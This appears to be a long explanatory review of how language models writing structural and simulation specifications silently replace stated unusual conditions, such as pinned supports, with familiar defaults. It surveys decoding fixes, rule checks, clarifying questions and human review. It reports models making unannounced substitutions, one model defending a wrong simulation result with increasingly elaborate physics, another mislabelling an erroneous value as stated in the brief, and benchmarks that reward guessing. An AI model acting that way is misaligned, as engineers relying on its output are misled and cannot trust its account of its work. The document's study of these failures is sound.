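The number α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) used α = 0.9, the value suggested for knowledge conflicts.

Suppose a model is about to write the last digit of a support line, where 0 means pinned and 1 means fixed. The second run uses the same prompt without the sentence "The column bases are pinned". These scores are invented:

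| | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Probability of 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the sentence | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5% |
| With the sentence | 5.0 | 5.4 | 40% |
| Adjusted, α = 0.9 | 1.9 × 5.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 6.80 | 1.9 × 5.4 − 0.9 × 6.0 = 4.86 | 87% |

The sentence had raised the probability of a pinned support considerably, but not by enough. The correction amplifies that shift until it wins.

In log odds, the prior here is 3.0 − 6.0 = −3.0, and the sentence adds 2.6. The adjusted value is −3.0 + 1.9 × 2.6 = 1.94. The method therefore leaves the prior unchanged and multiplies the evidence by 1 + α. In the earlier table of invented odds, wording that favored the right beam by 50 to 1, against a prior of 99 to 1, gave the right beam 34% of the time. With α = 0.9, this would rise to 94%.

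The method must fail if the model never registered the word "pinned", because the scores with and without the sentence are then the same and there is no difference to amplify. It could only help with conditions that a model registers but gives too little weight.

Running the model twice doubles the computation. The user also needs access to the scores, which usually means running an open model. Someone must also decide what to leave out of the second run. Removing one sentence works if the engineer already knows which condition is at risk. Removing the whole description leaves the model without any information about the structure, and the comparison may then amplify much else besides the support.

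### When the prompt is wrong

Training a model to follow the prompt more closely, or decoding in a way that favours the prompt, assumes that the prompt is right. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) distinguishes cases where the prompt should correct the model from cases where the model's knowledge is more reliable. It adds that too strong a correction can disrupt the output when the two already agree. *Task Matters* likewise found that pushing a model to rely on the prompt can do harm where the model should rely on its own knowledge.

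Suppose an engineer specifies a steel girder but types its stiffness as 20 GPa instead of 200. A model with a strong prior might use 200 and get the right answer, while a model that follows the prompt would use 20 and calculate every deflection as ten times too large. For the 6 m pinned beam in the earlier example, the calculated sag at mid-span would be 156 mm instead of 15.6 mm.

By the definition used here, silently changing 20 to 200 is a substitution, and it comes from the same tendency that turns a pinned support into a fixed one. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* proposes setting the balance separately for each token, using signs of conflict between the two sets of scores. That can avoid needless correction where the scores agree. But a typing error and a deliberate, unusual choice can produce the same conflict, and then the scores alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

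## Can questions, checks and divided work catch the errors that remain?

A clarifying question from the language model could catch a typo, such as an engineer entering 20 GPa instead of 200. Software can check the finished structural model, and developers can split the task into smaller steps with checks in between. These methods catch errors, but substitutions are hard to catch automatically because the resulting structure is usually sound.

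### What a successful run proves

A finite element program solves an equation of the form

Ku = f

where f lists the loads on the nodes and u lists the unknown movements. K describes the stiffness of the members and the way the supports hold them. To check its answer, the program puts u back into the equation and measures what is left over. Yang and Wang normally accept a solution only if

‖f − Ku‖ / ‖f‖ ≤ 10⁻⁵

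so the mismatch can be at most one part in 100,000 of the load. If a script fixes the ends of a beam that should be pinned, K describes the fixed beam, and the program calculates that beam's movements just as accurately. The engineer's request doesn't appear in the equation.

Yang and Wang produced an extreme example by switching off the rules that normally check a specification before the calculation. One of their impossible briefs, for a valve bracket, puts a load in a region that must stay empty. Their program treats empty space as material with a tiny stiffness, so it still solved the problem, and the result passed every numerical test. Its compliance, a measure of how much a structure gives under load, was about 380 million times that of the corrected bracket.

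The program would have rejected this brief if its rules had been switched on. The 13 rules check for faults such as supports that leave a part free to move. To find out what the rules miss, Yang and Wang inserted one fault at a time into the 47 reference specifications that pass all of them.

| Inserted fault | Caught |
| --- | --- |
| *Built to match a rule* | *145 of 148* |
| All forces set to zero | 47 of 47 |
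| Supports that hold the part in only one direction | 47 of 47 |
| Load moved into a region that must stay empty | 8 of 8 |
| Load moved onto a fully fixed support | 43 of 46 |
| *Changes the intended problem* | *21 of 226* |
| Force reversed | 0 of 47 |
| Force multiplied by 1,000 | 0 of 47 |
| Different share of material allowed | 0 of 47 |
| Solid pad added | 6 of 47 |
| Support moved to the opposite face | 15 of 38 |

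The rules caught 98% of the first group and 9% of the second. The 21 faults caught in the second group only happened to break a rule as a side effect. For example, a pad overlapped a region that had to stay empty, or most of the load ended up on a fixed support. Since the researchers planted these faults, the percentages don't measure how often a language model would make them.

None of the inserted faults changed a pinned support to a fixed one, but rules of this kind would be unlikely to detect that change. They test whether the supports leave the whole part free to move, and fixing a pinned end or adding a support under a free end only makes it harder to move. More generally, the rules describe what sound structures have in common, and a substitution usually produces an ordinary sound structure.

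The results on the 50 design briefs fit this. When GPT-6.1-Sol had tools but could not ask questions, it delivered six wrong specifications, and all six passed every rule. When Yang and Wang hid the rules' findings from the model, it still refused all three impossible briefs, so the rules had not caused those refusals either.

### Asking before building

In another condition, the language model could ask about an unclear point by offering two to four possible readings. An oracle, a program that held the reference answers, picked the matching option or, if none matched, supplied the missing facts. GPT-6.1-Sol then got all 50 briefs right, up from 44. It asked 59 questions, 14 about the seven incomplete briefs and 45 about 26 of the 40 complete ones.

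The perfect score is an upper bound on what questions could achieve with real engineers. The oracle always knew the intended design and could correct the model even when every option was wrong. An engineer may be unsure, give inconsistent answers, or not see how a requirement relates to the options. Yang and Wang also didn't check which of the 45 questions the briefs already answered, so the oracle may have supplied facts missing from briefs classed as complete.

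Most of the improvement came from the model filling fewer gaps with defaults. Five of the six corrected errors were on incomplete briefs, where the model had previously been told to guess. Letting it ask questions unsurprisingly helps there, but this is little evidence about whether asking prevents errors on conditions the prompt states.

The sixth was the television bracket with the unrequested bosses, which is the closest of the six to a substitution. GPT-6.1-Sol got this bracket right in all three runs where it could ask questions freely, and wrong in all five where it had tools but could not ask. That is encouraging, although the two authors disagreed about whether the bosses were an error at all. Asking can only help if the model treats the point as open. A model that is about to replace "pinned" with the more familiar "fixed" may not ask which was meant.

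Claude Opus 5.5 asked only seven questions, none of them about a complete brief. More questions could have prevented its two guesses, but probably not the two unit errors described earlier, because the model gave no sign of doubt about those values.

Yang and Wang also tried to reduce needless questions. They had GPT-6.1-Sol label the source of every value and ask only about those it labelled as assumed. It asked six questions, none about a complete brief, but its score fell to 47. On the television bracket, it labelled the extra solid regions as assumed and then added them without asking.

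These labels are also the closest test of the "Departures" section suggested earlier. When GPT-6.1-Sol had to label its values but couldn't ask questions, it delivered eight wrong specifications and marked the faulty item as assumed in all eight. It also marked something as assumed in 25 of the 39 correct specifications, not counting material properties. An engineer who reviewed every specification with such a label would have found all eight errors, but would have had to review 33 of the 47 specifications. Claude Opus 5.5 used the label less often, but in one of its errors it gave a stiffness 1,000 times too high and labelled the value as stated in the brief. A list of departures may therefore expose additions that a model can identify, but not mistakes it fails to detect.

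### When a system tells the model not to ask

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) presents a system built around Claude Sonnet 4.5 that settles the specification with the engineer before it builds anything in Abaqus, a commercial finite element program. The paper illustrates the need for this step with a request for a model of a cube under compression. The request gave no size, material or supports, but without the step a language model immediately wrote a 193-line script for a 10 mm steel cube with a fully fixed base. When the step was included, the model asked about all three. It also asked whether the base should be fully fixed or held only vertically, which would let the cube spread sideways.

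Their checklist for this step includes the instruction "Recognise standard configurations and don't over-ask about conditions they clearly imply." For supports, it gives three-point bending as an example of a standard set-up. This is a reasonable way to avoid dozens of needless questions, but it also encourages the model to fill in the usual supports whenever a request looks familiar. Models often missed changed details in the altered puzzles for the same reason, because the puzzles looked familiar. The instruction covers only implied conditions, and the checklist also requires the model to mark its assumptions in bold and have them confirmed. Lei and colleagues did not test a request that looks standard but has one unusual support.

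The system was tested three times on each of six benchmark problems, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the reference value. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, acted as the engineer, and its 134 reviews produced 27 requests for correction. All 27 concerned what the structural model was meant to represent, such as the direction of a load, rather than the software. The system could find and repair most of its own technical faults, but it needed outside review to identify when it had modelled the wrong thing. In one of the failed runs, however, it reported a stress of the right size with the wrong sign, and neither its automatic checks nor the reviewing model caught the error.

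### Dividing the work

The multi-call systems mentioned earlier give each language model call a small part of the task. In Geng and colleagues' system for three-dimensional buildings, the first call turns the description into a record with named fields for the grid, storey heights, supports, loads and materials. A second call works out a floor plan for each storey, so a grid cell with three storeys appears on the first three plans. Further calls place the nodes, girders, slabs and columns, then the supports and loads. The last two calls write the SAP2000 file. Between steps, programs check for faults such as duplicate nodes or a girder that ends where there is no node. If a floor fails, the system generates it again.

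This system was right in an average of 90% of runs across the ten buildings. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never succeeded, although they are larger than the open models the system used. Part of that gap comes from the SAP2000 template in the system's prompts. To measure the effect of dividing the work, Geng and colleagues removed or merged steps and ran each version ten times on three of the buildings.

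| Version | Building 1 | Building 2 | Building 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| No separate floor plans | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Nodes, girders and slabs in one call | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Whole SAP2000 file in one call | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Smaller steps help these models keep a large structure consistent. Without the floor plans, they duplicated nodes and created members with undefined ends. When a single call had to write the whole file, which can exceed 1,000 lines, it left out loads and assigned the wrong materials and cross-sections. None of these errors are substitutions, and all the buildings had fixed supports, so the comparison doesn't show whether dividing the work keeps a model from replacing an unusual condition with a familiar one.

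Dividing the work might help in one respect. The model would need to enter the support type in the record only once, and ordinary code could then write the digit for every support. That would give the model one chance to make the mistake instead of one per support. But if the model does make the mistake, every support will be wrong, and every later step will be consistent with the error.

*A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (Upadhyay and Reinhart, 2026) goes further by using templates written by people to produce all the code that solves the equations. The language model fills in the record and sometimes describes an unusual geometry. In a test with 15 prompts, only nine records were valid at first. After automatic retries, all 15 were valid and 97.1% of the fields were correct. The model could still replace an unusual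 specification with a familiar one when it fills in the record, but an engineer can check a short record much faster than a long script.

### What the checkpoints compare

A checkpoint can only find a disagreement between the things it compares. In *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the checkpoint in the version for flat frames compares the number of bays and storeys in the construction plan with those in the record. If the first call had misread a three-bay frame as a two-bay frame, a plan with two bays would match the record and pass.

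Another of their checks compares two separate calculations. One call works out where the nodes are, another works out where the members begin and end, and a program checks that every member begins and ends at a node. This will usually reveal an error in a storey height unless both calls make the same one. But only the first call assigns the supports, so there is no second answer to compare with its choice of "pinned" or "fixed".

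The system was right in 99% of runs on the 20 flat frames. It was also right in all 30 runs on descriptions by three architecture students, who used their own wording and loads but otherwise ordinary frames. One student described the wind as a load spread along the columns instead of the point loads in the benchmark, so the first call can preserve conditions that differ from those in the main test.

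### Rules that install their own defaults

The instructions for such systems can also favour the common version. When the flat-frame system builds the first storey, its expert rules require the model to find the nodes at height zero and give them fixed supports. The model also receives the support type from a field in the record, so it may follow a request for pinned supports, but it would have to go against the rule to do so. Geng and colleagues tested only frames with fixed bases.

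Upadhyay and Reinhart also build in common engineering values. If a prompt mentions an "aerospace bracket" without a material, the model may enter the aluminium alloy 7075-T6. This is default filling, and it's relatively harmless because the alloy appears in the record, where the engineer can see it. Their automatic check would not flag the choice, because it tests only whether the record makes physical sense.

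A format causes more trouble when it has no field for part of the request. The flat-frame system cannot represent cantilevers or diagonal braces, so it would have to drop or change them even if the language model had understood the request perfectly. Yang and Wang's format allows only one set of loads, so nine of their reference specifications combine forces that an engineer might have meant as separate cases.

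In all 14 sessions that produced a finished design, their software also changed a stated condition by itself, calculating the final version on a grid two to eight times finer than specified. In this program, a finer grid also allows finer details in the design, so the final calculation solved a slightly different problem. The change appears in the logs, but the system never asked the engineer to accept it.

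### Comparing the result with the request

To catch a substitution, someone has to compare the structural model with the original request. Chiang and He recommend writing the specification before using a language model, including the condition at every boundary and the units of every value. The engineer can then check each line of the specification against the matching part of the script. For the 6 m beam, this means reading the last digit of both support lines. Checking the structural model in the analysis program is safer than relying on the language model's summary, which may repeat the request correctly even if the script doesn't follow it.

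A hand check is useful if it tests a result that differs between the requested version and the common one. For the 6 m beam, that means checking the end moments rather than the support forces.

The graphene simulation described earlier shows how an uninformative check can let an error through. Chiang and He's reactor receives 100.5 cm³ of gas per minute, measured at standard temperature and pressure. At 300 K and the low pressure in the reactor, the gas takes up about 1,040 times as much space, so it should enter the 2.54 cm wide tube at 3.45 m/s. GPT used 14.6 m/s. The check at that stage covered the flow's pattern but not its speed, and the wrong value remained through 13 more prompts.

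Chiang and He therefore suggest building a simulation in stages and setting a numerical test for each stage in advance. One test checks for the familiar transport term that both assistants had wrongly used. The engineer switches off all chemical reactions and compares the methane at the inlet and the outlet. With nothing to consume the gas, a difference of more than 0.01% means the transport equation is wrong. With the reactions on, the same error looks like ordinary methane consumption. An engineer who suspects a particular substitution can often design a similar test by choosing a simple case in which the familiar version gives a visibly wrong answer.

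Asking the language model to check its own work is much less reliable. In one version of the simulation, graphene covered the surface about 200 times too fast. Claude defended the result over three prompts with increasingly detailed physical arguments. When the researchers went through the equations by hand, they found several errors, including an upside-down formula for the gas density.

Professional guidance also warns against relying on such checks. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* guidance tells engineers to treat a language model like an inexperienced junior colleague, give it one step at a time, and confirm analysis results with simplified calculations. Some of the guidance is dated, including the warning about poor arithmetic, which draws on an answer from GPT-4 in June 2025. The advice on independent checking is less dated. When a design needs an independent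 check, the checker should not use the same language model as the designer, or any tool based on it, because both could miss the same errors.

Even a different model may not be independent enough to catch substitutions. In the business process experiment, all ten models, from several companies, went back to the usual order on the reversed booking description. Models trained on similar text are likely to default to the same familiar version, so a second model may accept a fixed support for the same reason the first one wrote it.

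The Institution of Structural Engineers holds whoever used the language model responsible for the work, and wants a qualified engineer to check it once it is issued. That engineer needs the original request as well as the calculation, because a correct calculation for a beam with fixed ends doesn't show that the request was for pinned ends.

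## What kind of hallucination is this?

People use "hallucination" both for a chatbot inventing someone's birthday and for a language model writing fixed supports when the engineer asked for pinned ones. The best-known explanation of hallucination accounts well for the invented birthday but only partly for the wrong supports.

### Guessing when the knowledge is missing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining produces hallucinations and that the usual way of scoring models keeps them from disappearing. They begin by turning a language model into a classifier, which accepts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong answers. They then prove that

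error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often this classifier is wrong on an equal mix of valid answers and random errors. There are |V| valid answers, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and real frequencies and is usually small after pretraining.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the mix. With δ = 0, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Models do nearly as badly on facts that occur only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which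 occur many times.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but most tests discourage this. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

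These figures show that common scores favour guessing, but not how much of the guessing results from them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing ability and bad incentives as causes but don't separate the two empirically.

### When the answer is in the prompt

An engineer who writes "pinned" has supplied the necessary fact. In knowledge-driven hallucination, what the model has learned about typical cases overrides that fact. A reward for guessing doesn't directly explain this, because a test that compares the script with the request gives no points for a substitution, but it may explain why the model doesn't mention the change. Such a reward also explains default filling fairly well, because there the request omits a fact, and most tests reward supplying one over asking for it.

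The theory of Kalai and colleagues also covers substitutions, though. It takes the prompt into account, so the same answer can be valid for one prompt and wrong for another. In one example, an old type of language model that uses only the last two words has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". Those two words don't include "She" or "He", so the model must be wrong at least half of the time. A model that ignored "pinned" would have the same problem. Kalai and colleagues call this a poor model, a term they also use for a model that could represent the right rule but has learned it badly.

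The two explanations are therefore compatible, but knowledge-driven hallucination is more specific because it predicts that the wrong answer will be the common one.

| | Guessing a missing fact | Replacing a stated condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability the model gives its wrong answer | Often low, with many alternatives | Can be high |
| Wrong answers on repeated runs | Varied | Mostly the same |
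| Effect of rewarding "I don't know" | Fewer errors | Small if the model is sure of the common version |
| Effect of knowing more | Fewer errors once the model has learned the fact well | More errors if the common version becomes harder to displace |

The published examples fit the second row. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. In the process experiment, five models turned one reversed sales log into exactly the same standard process.

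This difference matters for a common remedy, which is to have a model answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The published scores imply that it reduced Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% to 9% of questions and its correct answers from 71% to 61%.

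For a substitution, the result would depend on how often the model makes it. If a model writes "fixed" for "pinned" in 2% of independent runs, both attempts would be wrong in only 0.04% of cases, so the filter would remove nearly all the errors. If the model writes "fixed" in 90% of runs, both attempts would be wrong in 81% of cases and both would be right in 1%. About 99% of the scripts that pass the filter would then be wrong, and the agreement between the attempts would make them look more reliable.

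Kalai and colleagues also suggest telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right is above 75%. In the earlier table of invented odds, the model gave the wrong beam a probability of 66% when the wording favoured the right one by 50 to 1, so under this rule it would say "I don't know". When the wording favoured the right beam by only 10 to 1, the model gave the wrong one a probability of 91% and would still answer with it. Even when the rule prevents a wrong answer, "I don't know" is a poor reply to an engineer who has already specified the beam.

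### Does knowing more make it worse?

Kourani and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on the standard descriptions, did badly on the unusual ones because its strong idea of the standard process overrode the text. Their event logs provide a sharper comparison. On the shuffled logs, Gemini's average similarity to the requested process was 0.80, the highest of the ten models. On the reversed logs it was 0.12, the second lowest. GPT-4.1 nano, a much weaker model, scored 0.28 on the shuffled logs and 0.57 on the reversed ones. Gemini's score on the shuffled logs makes poor reading an unlikely reason for its failure on the reversed ones. It may have failed because it recognised the standard process in them. However, each average covers only four outputs.

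The other models don't settle the question. Across all ten, models that scored higher on the standard descriptions tended to score slightly higher on the unusual ones (a correlation of about 0.3, calculated from the published averages). Without Command R and GPT-4.1 nano, the two weakest models on the standard descriptions, the correlation is about −0.6. We would expect this pattern if a model needs some ability to do the task at all, but further knowledge of the standard process lowers its score on the unusual descriptions. But with eight models, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong more than one time in ten.

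Training can also make a model better at reading prompts. Its accuracy on unusual specifications then depends on whether the weight it gives the wording grows faster than its prior for the common version. Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the common version, and the wording favours the unusual one by 50 to 1. It gets the unusual version right 85% of the time. More training raises the prior to 99 to 1. If the wording now favours the unusual version by 1,000 to 1, accuracy rises to 91%, but if it does so by only 100 to 1, accuracy falls to 50%.

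On the altered riddles, Google's newer model improved greatly, while Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Models were also more likely to fail an altered riddle if they could recite the original. These results suggest that general ability helps a model follow changes, but that knowing a particular item well makes changes to that item harder to follow. A newer model can therefore make fewer substitutions overall and still make them on the structures it knows best.

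More knowledge doesn't always help with missing facts either. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline to answer a question in the language, whereas a model with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Learning more Māori would improve the second model, but a model that replaces pinned bases with fixed ones would gain nothing from seeing more frames with fixed bases.

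### What tests of guessing measure

AA-Omniscience is a prominent test of whether models guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, such as the heating value of coal coke. Models get no documents or tools, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than answering wrongly. The "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + declined)

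so it covers only questions that the model failed to answer correctly. In the original results, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its rate was 26% because it declined more often. On a leaderboard from late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest rate was 1%, for the very small model MiniCPM5-1B. A score that low means that it almost never gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, which is valuable in a source of facts. It is no evidence that the model could write a script for a pinned frame.

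Jackson and colleagues state that they don't measure contradictions of the input, and a question like the one about coke contains no condition that a model could replace. Their formula wouldn't work for specifications either. A model asked for a script will usually write one, so there may be no declined or partly correct answers. In that case, the formula gives a rate of 100% whether the model failed once in 500 runs or every time.

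How often a model makes one kind of error can also be a poor predictor of how often it makes the other. On SimpleQA, o4-mini guessed on about 99% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Yet with the ordinary prompt, it followed the unusual business processes better than any other model, though it did badly on the altered puzzles.

### Where existing categories put it

Besides the division into faithfulness and factuality errors, researchers often distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. A wrong support is intrinsic, but that classification doesn't identify its cause. Kalai and colleagues give another intrinsic example, in which DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". They attribute the miscounting largely to models processing tokens instead of letters, and the reasoning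 model DeepSeek-R1 got the count right by spelling out the word.

*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* instead sorts hallucinations by source, separating those that come from vague or misleading prompts from those that come from the model itself. The same distinction separates default filling, which a vague prompt partly causes, from substitution, which comes from the model.

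Chiang and He report that existing taxonomies of code hallucinations use three classes: conflicts with the task requirements, with factual knowledge and with the context. Writing "fixed" instead of "pinned" conflicts with the task requirements, while calling an OpenSeesPy element type that doesn't exist conflicts with factual knowledge. Chiang and He's own list has eight categories, and the familiar transport term falls under errors in the form of an equation. They also think the existing taxonomies don't adequately cover cases in which a model defends a wrong result with sophisticated physics.

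A researcher can apply most of these labels to a single wrong script by comparing it with the prompt. "Knowledge-driven" names a cause, so justifying it also requires repeated runs or matched prompts.

### Is "hallucination" the right word?

Some definitions of hallucination exclude substitutions. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala that has no prompt and defines a hallucination as a statement that does not occur in the source documents. A script for an ordinary fixed frame could well occur in those documents, in which case it would not count as a hallucination. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, defines a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs. The line of a script that sets a support is an instruction to a program, so it is neither true nor false. This second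 definition fits better if the model introduces the script with "Here is your frame with pinned bases", because that sentence is false.

A second objection is that the model may have made a reasonable guess about a mistake in the prompt, as with the steel girder whose stiffness was typed as 20 GPa instead of 200. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory, because an error that depends on what the user meant can't be judged from the prompt and response alone. But this objection applies to only some substitutions. Specifying pinned bases doesn't look like a typing error, and when Yan and colleagues told models that altered problems were correct as written, scores rose by only about five points.

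A substitution can also be called a plain failure to follow instructions. Few people would say a model hallucinated when it wrote 52 words instead of 50, and using the wrong support breaks an instruction in the same way. The comparison is fair as to cause, but any user can count the words, while the wrong support changes every moment in the frame without leaving an obvious trace.

The best argument for keeping the word "hallucination" is that a silent change misleads the engineer, whatever caused it. If the model writes "I fixed the bases because frames of this kind usually have fixed bases", it has still disobeyed, but the engineer knows what the results describe. Without that sentence, the engineer will take 15 kNm for the moment in a pinned beam. Silently changing the girder's 20 GPa to 200 would also mislead the engineer, even if the model meant to correct an error. The model could instead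 use 200 and mention the correction, or ask. In its published rules for its models, OpenAI likewise prefers expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification to giving confident information that may be wrong.

The word "hallucination" rightly warns users that a model's output may be wrong, but it describes the cause poorly. It suggests remedies that work for missing facts, such as letting the model search for information. Kalai and colleagues note that search may not help with intrinsic hallucinations. A model can learn from the OpenSeesPy documentation how to write a pinned support, but not that this engineer wanted one. Loose use of the word also makes studies harder to combine. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

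### Wrong results that look normal

A reader can often spot an invented fact without seeing the prompt. When asked what "PGGB" stands for, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, which anyone who knows the abbreviation can reject at once. But if a model writes a script for a frame with fixed bases when the prompt specified a different kind, a reader needs the prompt to notice the error, because the script runs and describes a common type of frame.

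Kourani and colleagues call this the "plausibility trap": the output is coherent and well formed, which hides that it doesn't represent the input. Chiang and He use "false summit" for a simulation that converges and looks physically plausible but contains the wrong physics. In their reactor, the familiar transport term could make about 73% of the methane disappear in a limiting case. The researcher building the model had no training in fluid mechanics, and Chiang and He argue that only someone with more knowledge can see such errors. That is true of the transport term, but expertise alone doesn't help with the fixed bases, because an expert knows that fixed bases are normal.

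Reviewers have good reason to treat a familiar design as a sign that the work is right. Most requests are ordinary, so most ordinary-looking scripts are correct. Familiarity is an unreliable sign when the request is unusual, because a substitution removes the feature a reviewer would have noticed. In the frame with a missing upper corner, a reviewer is more likely to question the correct drawing, which looks unfinished, than the wrong one, which looks complete.

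Suppose five of 100 requests specify pinned bases, and the model writes fixed bases for one of those five but makes no other mistakes. A reviewer who queries only unusual scripts will query the four with pinned bases, which are correct, and approve the 96 with fixed bases, including the one that is wrong. A reviewer who instead compares the five unusual requests with their scripts will find the error after at most five comparisons.
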